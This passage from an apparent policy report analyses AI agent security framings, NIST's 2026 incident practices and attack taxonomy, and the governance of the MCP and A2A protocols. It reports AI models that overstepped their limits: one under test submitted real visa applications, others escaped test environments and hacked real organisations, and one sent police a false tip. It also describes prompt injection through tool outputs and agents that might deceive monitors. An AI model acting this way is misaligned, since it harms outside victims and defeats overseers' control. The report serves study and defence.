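| Did security fail? | No, if the company set the permission as it intended | Yes, because nobody had to approve a large commitment | Yes, if the agent had reason to think someone would want to be asked |
| Who should have prevented it? | Whoever set the permission, or the supplier of a tool with no spending limit | The company using the agent | The model's developer, and the company if it left out vital context |
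| What record is needed? | Who authorised the agent, for what and until when | The approval rule, any alerts and who responded | What the agent read, planned and did, and how it had behaved in tests |
| Who pays? | The company, unless a supplier's control failed | The company | The company at first, perhaps with a claim against the developer |

If agent security is framed as infrastructure, whether it failed depends on the permission the company gave the agent. If the agent's token allowed it to renew supplier contracts of any size, every check worked and the renewal was an expensive business mistake. If the company had a $100,000 limit but its software could not record that limit in the token, the agent had more authority than anyone intended, and security failed. Anthropic noted that protocols support such fine-grained limits unevenly, so the fault may lie partly with a software supplier.

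The OpenID Foundation's proposed log would name the agent, the person behind it and the authority that issued the token. It would also record what the token allowed, when it was valid, any narrowing of its permissions and the final decision to accept it. In this case the log would show that the agent was entitled to renew, which would help the supplier hold the company to the contract.

Under the operations framing, a behavioural baseline might not have helped. A $1 million renewal stands out if the agent usually renews contracts worth $20,000, but not if it renews a $1 million contract every month. Requiring a person to approve anything above a fixed amount works in either case. Rollback would probably fail, since the supplier would have to agree to cancel. Holding the renewal for a day before sending it would have given the manager a chance to stop it.

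Under the conduct framing, the answer depends on what the agent could see. If it had read a note in the contract file about negotiating first, it should have asked, and testing might have revealed that it tends not to ask. If the note was in the manager's inbox, which the agent could not open, even a careful agent might have gone ahead. Anthropic has acknowledged that the importance of an action often depends on context the model lacks. Still, $1 million is a large enough commitment that a developer could train an agent to pause over it even without that context.

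The submissions contain less about who pays. The Future of Life Institute argued that the people and organisations that develop, deploy and operate agents should be liable for the contracts agents make and the harm agents cause. This would stop anyone from blaming the agent, but it does not settle how the developer and customer would split the cost. The OpenID Foundation suggested learning from payment card networks, which already have rules on liability. Without such rules for agents, the company named on the contract would probably pay first. Its insurer may not cover the loss, given the wave of insurance exclusions that The Box Commons reported to NIST.

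### Where the choice changes a requirement

Much of the difference between the infrastructure and operations framings is emphasis. The OpenID Foundation wanted monitoring and a quick way to shut off an agent's access, while the Cybersecurity Coalition wanted security teams to understand each agent's permissions and connections. Both wanted people to be able to review what an agent had done. TechNet (2026) endorsed principles that cover the model, its tools and the deployment environment together. Companies would buy many of the same things whichever advice they followed.

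The choice of framing changes what a standard would require for human approval. The OpenID Foundation wants the authorisation system to enforce rules that people have set in advance. The contract software would then block a large renewal unless a manager had approved it, and an auditor could test this in minutes by trying to renew without approval. If a standard instead requires "meaningful" human oversight, the company needs trained people with enough time to read what they approve, and the auditor has to examine months of their decisions. The Future of Life Institute warned that people gradually lose the skill to check work they have handed over, so a company may still have the authority to stop an agent but no longer be able to use it well.

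Infrastructure can also replace some operational work. A company whose tokens last four months needs someone who can cancel a stolen one at any hour. If its tokens last five minutes, most stolen ones will expire before anyone can respond, although the company still needs a way to stop a hijacked agent from requesting more. A five-person firm could rent a gateway that issues short-lived tokens far more easily than it could staff a night shift. It would then depend on whoever runs the gateway, which raises TechNet's worry about "pay to play" identity schemes.

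Having a control is also different from running it well. Microsoft's *NIST RFI* matches an agent-security toolkit to the questions in NIST's notice. Software produced the mapping by analysing the toolkit's code, without checking how the toolkit behaves in use. Reviewers are told to attach logs and audit samples from live systems. The code alone might satisfy an infrastructure requirement, but an operations requirement would also need the logs.

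Framing agent security as conduct changes the requirements most, because it moves some of the work to model developers. A customer can restrict an agent's access and monitor its actions, but usually cannot retrain its model. A conduct standard would therefore have to include requirements for developers to test for harmful choices and tell customers the results. The Foundation for American Innovation proposed user credentials on the grounds that restricting a model's behaviour is not enough for highly capable agents.

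Anthropic and the Future of Life Institute would not rely on good behaviour either. Anthropic expects that no model will ever resist every attack, and it wants an environment in which even a compromised agent cannot do catastrophic damage. The institute wants fixed controls to come before any AI monitor, because a capable agent might deceive another AI but not a rule that does no reasoning. The dispute is therefore about whether to add conduct requirements to infrastructure requirements.

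Anthropic's example of an agent that works out salaries from budget files is a good argument for adding requirements for agent conduct. The company using the agent could take away the files, but then it could not use the agent for budgeting. Monitoring might reveal the problem, though perhaps only after the agent had told someone a colleague's pay. An agent that reliably declined to piece together confidential facts would be better than either, but the field has no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic asked NIST for shared terms instead of a strict pass-or-fail test, because the same initiative by an agent can be welcome in one company and harmful in another. Standards writers will find infrastructure requirements much easier to finish first, because an auditor can already check details such as whether a token expires after ten minutes.

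## What NIST published next, and whose requests appear in it

By early December 2026, NIST had published work on agent identity, incidents and attack terminology, and much of it resembles what commenters had requested. But NIST had announced its identity work and its preference for industry-led standards before the comment period closed. A series of escapes by agents from test environments in the summer of 2026 could explain much of the rest. The closest match to a specific request is a new definition of an incident that covers harm caused by an agent nobody has attacked.

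### Work announced before the comments closed

NIST took comments on a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from 5 February to 2 April 2026. The paper came from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds demonstration systems from commercial products. The centre was considering a project on how to identify agents and control what they may do, and it named OAuth and MCP among the standards it might use. At this stage it only wanted organisations to describe their experience.

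On 17 February NIST put up a web page for a broader programme. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) has the stated aim of fostering "industry-led technical standards and open protocols", along with "cementing U.S. dominance" in the technology. Its work falls into three parts:

- NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines for industry to build on. It also works with other agencies to keep a leading American role in international standards bodies.
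- NIST looks for obstacles that stop agent protocols from working together, while the National Science Foundation pays for security work on open-source projects.
- NIST researches how agents can prove who they are, and develops security tests that can inform protocols and help buyers compare products.

The initiative places no duties on companies. They could reply to the request for information by 9 March, comment on the identity paper by 2 April, or sign up by 20 March for a listening session on their sector.

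The request for information was still open when NIST announced both projects, so the comments as a whole cannot have caused either one. A January filing could in theory have done so, but only if NIST read it, agreed with it and published a paper within weeks. The trade associations that asked for industry-led standards did so in March, after NIST had promised them in February.

The same applies to identity, although NIST's January notice had not mentioned it. NIST had been collecting views on agent identity for a month by the time the comment period closed, so some commenters may have been responding to NIST's interest.

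Comments could still have changed the content of the work. NIST told readers that their replies would help "shape the Initiative", and two articles on its cybersecurity blog covered identity later in the year. On 27 August, Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation (Fisher, 2026). On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which Fisher and Galluzzo co-wrote, covered the design of systems that manage those identities. A company can use such articles when it plans a system, but a blog post has less authority than a NIST guideline and gives an auditor no agreed requirements to check.

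Commenters most often asked for extensions to existing guidance, and the control overlays would provide them more directly than anything else NIST has planned. An overlay might specify how soon the invoice agent's credentials expire and which payments need a second approval.

The August 2025 proposal, then called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), contained nothing companies could apply. It is less clear how far the agent overlays have progressed since then. NIST planned the overlays before it received the comments, so even a finished overlay would be weak evidence that the comments had influence. Better evidence would be a control in the finished overlay that was missing from NIST's early drafts and that only a few commenters had suggested.

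### The October incident practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST's agent-security centre published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NSA handles signals intelligence and helps to protect military systems, and CISA advises on protecting civilian networks. The document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies add that it "may also apply" to companies that deploy such agents.

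One of the incidents Anthropic disclosed that month shows what they had in mind. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model under test that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. Between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

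The practices follow the order in which a developer would handle such an event. Before a test, the developer gives the agent only the access it needs and tells it clearly where the task ends. Where possible, the developer also restricts the agent to a strict list of approved addresses, reached through a monitored gateway. A list containing only the practice site would have prevented the visa applications. The agencies also want developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in a system's setup, and to block ways for them to copy their own models elsewhere.

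Developers should also rehearse their response, score the severity of incidents and give outsiders a way to report them. During a test, they should monitor the agent and check that the monitors work. If something goes wrong, they should keep the evidence, shut the activity down and strengthen containment before starting again. They should then deal with the people affected, notify the government and publish information. Hoefer adds that the agencies want tamper-resistant logs and root-cause analysis. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the agencies also want senior executives more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

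Most of this is existing security practice. NIST, NSA and CISA refer throughout to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing cyber risk, and build on NIST's incident response guide, Special Publication 800-61. The definition of an incident is newer. A "super intelligence control incident" occurs when an agent does something significant and "uninstructed" that breaches either the limits its operator placed on the task or the safeguards meant to keep people in charge. An event can meet this definition even if it affects nobody outside the company.

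"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The agencies treat prompt injection as a form of instruction, so an action that results from it does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. They describe the new category by its source, which is an AI system, and the older category of cybersecurity incidents by its target, which is a computer system or information. One event can fall into both categories, as when an agent under test breaks into another company's network.

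Applied to cases from the comments and from recent news, the definition gives some clear answers and some doubtful ones:

| Case | Control incident? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A model under test submits real visa applications | Yes | It left the practice task that its operator had set |
| A hidden instruction makes the invoice agent pay an attacker | No | An attacker directed the payment |
| An agent with no spending limit renews a $1 million contract | Probably not | It broke no stated limit, though the company might claim an implied one |
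| The same agent ignores a written $100,000 limit | Yes | It broke its operator's policy, even if its credentials allowed the renewal |
| An agent without email access sends a message in a calendar invitation | Probably | Withholding email implied a limit on sending messages |
| An agent misreads an instruction and deletes too many emails | Unclear | The user did ask for deletions, but not for these |

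The words "implicit" and "significant" in the definition leave some cases in doubt. The definition covers "implicit" policies as well as explicit ones, so a company could decide after an event that a limit had been obvious all along. It also covers only "significant" actions, and the agencies have left a common scale of severity for future work. Two companies could therefore classify the same event differently and both be following the guidance.

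The new definition largely addresses Anthropic and Microsoft's complaint that federal rules do not fit harm by an agent with properly granted access. But the gap was perhaps narrower than they suggested, since the existing federal definition already includes violations of security policies and acceptable-use policies. A security team could have classified some of these events as incidents before October, although the old definition did not distinguish actions initiated by an agent from those initiated by an intruder.

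The agencies have not described the new category consistently. In a press release four days later, the NSA (2026) defined control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" that fall outside the user's intent. This definition excludes an escape that affects nobody, which the joint document includes. It could also cover a prompt injection, since the user does not intend that. The NSA urged all organisations that use AI to adopt the practices, although the agencies wrote them mainly for developers and testers.

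NIST's definition fits the conduct framing because it counts what an agent does without an attacker as a kind of failure. To prevent such failures, NIST still relies mostly on the other two framings, infrastructure and operations. None of the ten headings mentions training a model to behave better, and the technical measures concern access, networks, instructions and ways to stop an agent.

### Why the practices appeared in October

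Johnson links the practices to a summer when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies reported that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites. Many researchers at these companies thought there could have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes. Cybersecurity experts told Johnson's publication that the test environments had lacked strong technical controls and outside monitoring tools, both of which the agencies recommended.

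The contents fit that explanation. Commenters wrote mostly about agents in ordinary business use, such as paying invoices or signing contracts. The October document is about test environments, copied models and agents that communicate with each other through unauthorised channels. If NIST had based the document mainly on the docket, it would probably have started with companies that deploy agents, instead of adding them as a possible second audience.

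NIST had also held a separate workshop on incidents on 14 May, in response to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and other groups attended. The subjects included attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST was therefore discussing harm without an attacker before the summer's escapes, and some of the companies that submitted comments may have made the same points at the workshop.

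Political pressure came last. Hoefer recounts that the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, the task force put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the reporting process. The practices came out the next day. Three agencies are unlikely to have written ten detailed practices in a week, so the White House probably affected the date more than the contents.

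### The objection about outside victims

Ariel Parnes objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026) that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". The argument suits the business of Mitiga, the cloud incident-response company Parnes co-founded, which helps organisations deal with attacks. That interest is a reason to check the objection against the document, but it doesn't justify dismissing it.

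One of the agencies' ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, and another includes a channel for outsiders to report what has happened to them. Both require the developer to act. The developer also holds the logs, so a hospital that finds an unknown agent in its network may not be able to tell whose agent it is or whom to call.

A second Anthropic incident supports Parnes. Hoefer reports that one of the company's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police, who learned of it in early October, criticised the delay of roughly two months. Even the best reporting practices would not have helped them for most of that time, because Anthropic did not yet know it had anything to report.

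NIST's older incident-response guide applies to any organisation that suffers a break-in, whether a person or an agent is responsible. NIST plans to update the guide, and has listed the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work.

The law doesn't fill the gap either, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI notes that the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators.

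Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed, and when engineers knew, could help a plaintiff or prosecutor build a case against the company as much as it helps other developers. A developer that follows voluntary guidance may therefore prefer to write a short report, which could leave victims without the details they would need to prove a claim.

### The draft attack taxonomy

On 9 November NIST released a draft that covers the events its October definition leaves out. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) classifies attacks on AI systems by the type of machine learning, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also describes ways to prevent attacks or limit the damage. NIST had published earlier editions under the same title, and this one adds a separate index for attacks on agents.

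NIST wants developers, deployers, evaluators and others to use the same terms. The draft does not require an organisation to adopt any control, and it is open for comment until 18 December. If a customer hires two firms to test the invoice agent for prompt injection, it can compare their results only if both firms mean the same thing by the term. NIST also intends the terms to inform later standards, which could cite individual entries.

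NIST (2026) said the draft drew on a literature review, conversations with experts and its own research. It did not mention the comments on agent security. Those comments could still have influenced the draft, because Maia Hamin, its listed author, also co-wrote NIST AI 800-5, which summarizes them. Her role in both documents does not show that any particular comment influenced the draft.

### Matching requests to results

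For each main request, the table gives the closest result and the most plausible reason NIST might have done the same without the comments.

| Request | Who made it | Closest result | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend existing frameworks | Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, CSET and others | The October practices cite the Cybersecurity Framework throughout; the planned overlays adapt the 800-53 catalogue | NIST usually builds on its own guidance and proposed the overlays in August 2025 |
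| Give agents their own identity | OpenID Foundation, Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare, Ericsson | The concept paper and the two blog articles | The concept paper came out on 5 February |
| Keep standards voluntary and led by industry | Nearly all the trade associations | The initiative's stated aim; ten voluntary practices | NIST does not regulate and announced the aim on 17 February |
| Recognise harm by an agent acting within its access | Anthropic, Microsoft | The definition of a control incident | NIST's own notice raised the subject; the May workshop; the summer's escapes |
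| Enforce limits outside the model | Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike, Frontier Model Forum | Lists of approved addresses and a monitored gateway | Ordinary security practice; the summer's escapes |
| Use independent assessors | Future of Life Institute | A recommendation to work with independent outside auditors | Public criticism of how AI companies choose their testers |
| Make incident reporting mandatory | Future of Life Institute | A voluntary practice of notifying the government | White House demands for disclosure |

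The first three rows are poor evidence of influence because NIST's plans came before the comments or followed its usual way of working. The rows on external limits and independent assessors are only slightly better evidence. Many security specialists would have recommended such limits after the summer's escapes, even without reading the docket. According to Johnson, critics had also complained that Anthropic and OpenAI relied too heavily on a few little-known research organisations for testing.

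The definition of a control incident is the best candidate for a request that influenced NIST's text. The request was specific, NIST acted on it after the comments closed, and the result resembles what Anthropic and Microsoft had described. But NIST's January notice had already listed security failures by uncompromised agents as one of three risks. At most, the two companies probably helped turn a risk NIST had already recognised into a category of incident. Showing even that would require early drafts or records of meetings.

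The table also includes requests that NIST did not fully meet. The Future of Life Institute asked for mandatory reporting and got a voluntary practice. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies asked for minimum engineering requirements, but the October practices contain no binding ones. NIST has no power to regulate, so it could not have granted either request in full, and these outcomes are not much evidence that it favoured industry.

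### What research on federal rules suggests

Political scientists have studied in more detail how comments influence binding federal rules. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They recorded whether each commenter wanted more or less regulation, then checked which way the rule changed between the proposal and the final version. Agencies tended to move rules in the direction that business commenters wanted. The study found no such pattern for other groups.

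The evidence is mixed. Marissa Martino Golden's earlier study, *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998), examined about ten rules from three agencies and found no consistent favour towards business. The later study was larger but still observational, so businesses might have succeeded because they wrote more useful comments, or because they had also lobbied the agency in private.

Private contact can be very unequal. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution. Industry submitted about four-fifths of the comments. The share from companies and their associations in the Technology Policy Institute's list on agents was only a little lower, at nearly three-quarters. Before the agency proposed a rule, industry had more than a hundred times as many informal contacts with it as public interest groups did. If NIST's work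 on agents is similar, the meetings and workshops may matter more than the comments in the docket.

Businesses could have less or more influence over voluntary guidance than over these rules. An agency that writes a binding rule must respond to significant comments, and a company can take it to court for ignoring them. NIST has no such duty to people who answer a request for information, so they have less power to threaten a lawsuit. But companies can ignore voluntary guidance they dislike, which gives NIST a reason to find out what they will accept before it writes anything. The text may then need little change.

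The method used for federal rules does not work on the January consultation, because NIST had not yet published a draft to compare with the result. It would work on the attack taxonomy once NIST publishes the final version, because researchers could then compare that version with the November draft, see which definitions changed and check who had asked for each change.

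## How companies set the working protocols

By the time NIST asked for comments in January 2026, companies had largely settled how AI agents connect to outside tools. The dominant format is Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), which rival companies adopted within months of its release without any committee choosing it. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) now oversees MCP, but eight people have the final say, all from companies in the foundation's top membership tier.

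### What happens in a tool call

Suppose the invoice agent needs to find an order in the company's database. The application that runs the agent contains an MCP client, and a small program called the MCP server provides access to the database.

1. The client asks the server which tools it offers. The server returns each tool's name, a description in plain language and the inputs it needs.
2. The application gives this list to the model along with the user's task.
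3. The model picks a tool and writes a request, such as a search for order 4417.
4. The client sends the request in MCP's format. The server searches the database and returns the order.
5. The application adds the order to the text the model is reading, and the model decides what to do next.

By default, the client waits for the answer. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Handle Long-Running MCP Tool Calls with the Tasks Extension* describes an optional extension for slow jobs, such as preparing a long report. It lets the client check back later for the result.

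The model never accesses the database directly, so a company can put its own checks in the client or the server. But the model reads both the tool's description and the result, and either could contain a prompt injection. MCP specifies how messages are sent, but it can't determine whether their contents should be trusted.

### How rivals came to share one protocol

Two Anthropic engineers, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, started MCP, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers. Along with the specification, Anthropic published software development kits (SDKs), ready-made code for building clients and servers. It also supplied finished servers for services such as GitHub, Slack and Google Drive, so developers could connect an agent to these services without writing a connector.

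OpenAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic, adopted MCP in March 2025. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, confirmed support for it in April, and Microsoft added support to its VS Code editor in May. OpenAI could have promoted its own format, but it would have had to persuade developers to write a second set of servers. Adopting MCP let it use the servers that already existed.

Downloads of the TypeScript kit, one of the two most popular, show how quickly this happened. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), an online guide, takes the figures from public software registries and updates them monthly.

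| Month | Downloads of the TypeScript kit | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 13,822 | Anthropic released MCP on the 25th |
| December 2024 | 102,851 | Several makers of coding tools announced support |
| April 2025 | 4.2 million | OpenAI had adopted MCP the month before |
| May 2025 | 20.9 million | Microsoft added MCP to VS Code |
| November 2025 | 35.0 million | Anthropic still owned the project |
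| October 2026 | 295.6 million | The foundation had overseen MCP for ten months |

In the 30 days to mid-November 2026, developers and their systems downloaded the TypeScript and Python kits about 656 million times. That is far more than the number of people using MCP, because automated systems often download a kit again when they rebuild a program. The growth of MCP's official registry, where publishers can list their servers, is more informative than the download total. The registry grew from nearly 2,000 entries to 64,935 in a year. The earlier count of 70,000 servers, from February 2026, used a different method, so the difference does not indicate a decline.

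A developer who builds on a kit also gets its default design choices, often without having read the specification, so the people who maintain the official kits affect how thousands of products behave. The project's top tier of support now includes six kits, each for a different programming language.

On 9 December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the new AAIF. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed goose, a program for running agents. ITPro reported Anthropic's promise in *Anthropic says MCP will stay 'open, neutral, and community-driven'*. MCP was already the common standard by then, which had raised the question of whether competitors could safely depend on something Anthropic owned. The donation mainly answered that question.

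### Who decides what goes into MCP

MCP had no formal governance system until July 2025, two months after monthly downloads of one of its kits had passed 20 million. In *Model Context Protocol Governance*, Soria Parra (2025), one of MCP's inventors, proposed the system, a hierarchy of maintainers with authority to approve changes. The Model Context Protocol (2025) blog announced at the same time that anyone could propose a change to the specification by submitting a Specification Enhancement Proposal.

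Anyone can still submit a proposal, but few people can accept it. Two lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, have final authority. Below them, six core maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. They include Paul Carleton of Anthropic, Nick Cooper of OpenAI and Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services (AWS). The Model Context Protocol governance document lets the lead maintainers veto any decision and appoint or remove core maintainers. It calls their role "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a half-joking term from the open-source community.

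The document also says these positions belong to individuals, not their employers, so a maintainer who changes jobs keeps the position and no company can simply send a replacement. But Bucknall and colleagues point out that all eight people currently work for the foundation's eight top-tier members. An engineer may sincerely try to act for the whole community and still know much more about their employer's needs than about anyone else's.

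Changing the hierarchy is harder than changing the protocol. On 5 December 2025, four days before Anthropic announced the donation, Soria Parra (2025), in *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures*, proposed that only lead maintainers could suggest amendments to the governance rules. Two-thirds of the core maintainers must then approve, after a comment period of at least five days. The stated aim was to avoid constant arguments over the rules. If one lead maintainer leaves, the other chooses the successor. Soria Parra also considered electing new lead maintainers but rejected this as slow and potentially disruptive.

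MCP's two lead maintainers can prevent a vote on any amendment that would make the project's leadership more accountable, but they can't adopt one without the agreement of the core maintainers and the Linux Foundation's legal entity for the project. Bucknall and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in concluding that only the lead maintainers can decide to make this change.

The system does have safeguards. Maintainers must record their decisions and the discussions behind them where others can read them, and lead maintainers should explain their reasoning in public. The lead maintainers have also shared some power. Delimarsky joined them in April 2026, when the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog described preventing bottlenecks as an aim of the whole system, and Spahr-Summers no longer has an active role. But none of the rules lets the wider community remove a lead maintainer it has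 lost confidence in.

### Who runs the foundation

The foundation's governing board sets the budget and reviews projects that want to join, while a technical committee oversees its technical vision and recommended practices. Neither normally decides the format of MCP messages. According to The Stack, the Linux Foundation responded to worries about control by saying that each project's maintainers make the technical decisions and that "no single member can steer things unilaterally".

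Companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation pay $350,000 for platinum membership of the Agentic AI Foundation, $200,000 for gold, or between $5,000 and $75,000 for silver, where the price depends on their number of employees. Approved universities, non-profits and government bodies can join free as associates, but they can't vote.

The charter allows at most eight platinum members, and all eight places have been full since the launch. The platinum members are AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each platinum member appoints one person to the governing board, and the gold members together choose one more. Silver members have no seat. The foundation had 247 members in August 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026), so about 3% of them held eight of the nine board seats. The technical committee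 has eight seats, all for platinum members.

During a three-year startup period, any platinum member that has contributed a project can also veto changes to the charter, new rules, a higher platinum cap and the admission of new projects. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI hold this veto.

A comparison with two other Linux Foundation bodies shows that these arrangements are unusual. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) hosts Kubernetes, the standard software for running programs across many servers. The PyTorch Foundation hosts PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models.

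| | AAIF | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on platinum members | Eight | None | None |
| Board seats for gold members | One in total | One per five members, up to three | One per three members |
| Board seats for silver members | None | One per ten members, up to three | One per ten members, up to three |
| Other board seats | None | Two committee chairs and two elected developers | One associate member and one from the technical council |
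| Main technical committee | One seat per platinum member | Board, users and project maintainers choose nine members, who help to choose two more | Seats for platinum members, gold members and projects |
| Veto for founding donors | Three years | None | None |

The AAIF had 18 gold members when it launched. Its rules gave them one shared board seat, whereas CNCF's formula would have given them three and PyTorch's six. CNCF also has an advisory board for companies that use its software but do not sell it, and its charter rejects "pay-to-play" decisions. The AAIF has no equivalent of either. Users and public-interest groups have no formal standing in it, as Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) also note in *Agentic AI*.

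The foundation and its projects are also less separate in practice than they are formally. An MCP lead maintainer chairs the technical committee, and a core maintainer is the co-chair. Another core maintainer sits on both the committee and the governing board.

Members outside the platinum tier can still influence the early stages of the work. David Nalley, an AWS director who chairs the governing board, reports in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026) that the foundation set up seven working groups, including ones on identity and trust and on security and privacy. Members of every tier can join the groups, and anyone can watch the technical committee's meetings. The groups send their proposals to the board and the committee, so a silver member can help write a proposal but has no vote on what happens to it.

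### The argument for concentrated control

A small group can keep a design coherent. If dozens of companies each add the features they want, the protocol becomes larger and developers find it harder to build products that work together. MCP's rules keep the core group small for this reason. Speed also matters because agents change quickly. By July 2026, the project had issued five versions of the specification in 20 months.

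Nalley cites MCP Apps, an extension that Anthropic and OpenAI developed together, as evidence that the foundation's structure works. The extension lets a tool return something interactive, such as a chart or a form, instead of plain text. Nalley credits MCP's move to neutral governance with making the collaboration possible, but the timing makes that doubtful. MCP Apps came out on 26 January 2026, seven weeks after the donation, and built on earlier work by OpenAI and independent developers. OpenAI had by then been using MCP for ten months. The donation may have made cooperation easier, but the companies had good reasons to cooperate without it.

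Bucknall and colleagues accept that concentrated control might help MCP and even improve security by letting leaders push through an unpopular fix. They do not accuse anyone of abusing it, but they object that only one of the arrangements, the foundation's three-year startup period, has an end date. If rapid growth justifies giving a few people so much authority, the arrangements should specify what happens when growth slows.

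MCP's open licence lets dissatisfied developers legally copy it and develop their own version. This possibility is a real check on small open-source projects but a weak one on MCP, because a copy would start without MCP's tens of thousands of servers, and most of the companies that could afford to promote the copy already support MCP through the foundation.

PyTorch, the most useful comparison, also has a lead maintainer with final authority, but a large enough majority of its core maintainers can remove that person. MCP could adopt the same rule without adding any meetings to the approval of changes. The need for speed is a much better reason to give the lead maintainers a veto over technical decisions than to make them impossible to remove.

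### A2A joins the same foundation

Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents communicate with each other, while MCP connects an agent to its tools. Each agent publishes a card, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. If the invoice agent needs a supplier's agent to confirm a delivery, it reads that agent's card, sends the task and receives the result. The first stable version, released in March 2026, added signed cards so that an agent can check who issued a card.

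Google launched A2A in April 2025 with more than 50 partners and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. In August 2025, IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A. By August 2026 more than 150 organisations supported it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), and Huawei was using it to connect its phone assistant to other companies' apps. A2A spread much as MCP did, except that Google recruited partners before the launch and gave up ownership much sooner.

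The two protocols have different rules for making decisions. Wang and Zhang (2026) report in *Agentic Analysis for Agentic Infrastructure* that, in March 2026, A2A's steering committee had one seat each for Google, Microsoft, Cisco, AWS, Salesforce, SAP, IBM and ServiceNow. A maintainer can approve a routine change. If people disagree about a change to the specification, the committee votes, and approval takes at least 51%, or five of the eight votes if every member takes part. Google therefore cannot win a vote alone, and no individual at A2A has the powers of MCP's lead maintainers.

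Independent contributors cannot join the committee during an 18-month startup phase. If that phase began with the donation in June 2025, it ends in December 2026. Wang and Zhang (2026) clarify in a later paper, *Revisiting Sustainability by Design in AI Protocol Governance*, that the restriction applies only to committee membership. Anyone can already contribute to A2A or become a maintainer.

A2A moved from the wider Linux Foundation to the AAIF on 17 August 2026. The AAIF's board and technical committee now oversee both MCP and A2A, but Forkast, a technology news site, reported that the two remain separate projects with their own steering committees. The AAIF was therefore right to announce that its projects are governed "in the same place", but not that they are governed "in the same way". It did not mention A2A's steering committee or any change to its voting rules in the announcement.

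Cisco, Salesforce, SAP, IBM and ServiceNow had votes on A2A's specification, but none of them is a platinum member of the foundation that now hosts it. Anthropic and OpenAI have seats on the foundation's board but had none on A2A's committee.

Anthropic, Block and OpenAI could each have vetoed A2A's admission, but none did. This is evidence against the fear that they would use the veto to keep out competitors, but only mild evidence, because A2A doesn't compete directly with MCP. Many companies use the two together.

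### What A2A's public discussions show

To test whether a more open process spreads influence more widely, Wang and Zhang also compared A2A with ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Taking part in an Ethereum proposal requires no seat or membership. Proposals advance by rough consensus in a public forum, and anyone can implement one before the discussion ends.

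The researchers collected 6,030 posts and comments from the projects' public pages, then removed automated messages and very short ones. This left 4,323, with 4,181 about A2A and 142 about ERC-8004. They had a language model label each one by the kind of argument it made and whether its writer supported the proposal. They also checked the employers of the most active contributors by hand and mapped who had taken part in the same discussions.

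| | A2A | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical arguments | 62.1% | 74.3% |
| Arguments about process | 25.4% | 13.9% |
| Records on trust and security | 4.0% | 34.5% |
| Inequality of participation (Gini coefficient) | 0.779 | 0.804 |
| Share of connections held by the three most connected people | 14.9% | 32.3% |

The Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same number of connections to other participants and approaches 1 if a few people have nearly all of them. Both scores are very high, and connections were slightly more concentrated in the open process. Allowing anyone to take part did not make everyone influential under either set of rules. Two of A2A's three most connected people worked for Google and the other for Microsoft, while 333 of the 771 people in its network had never shared a discussion with anyone else in it.

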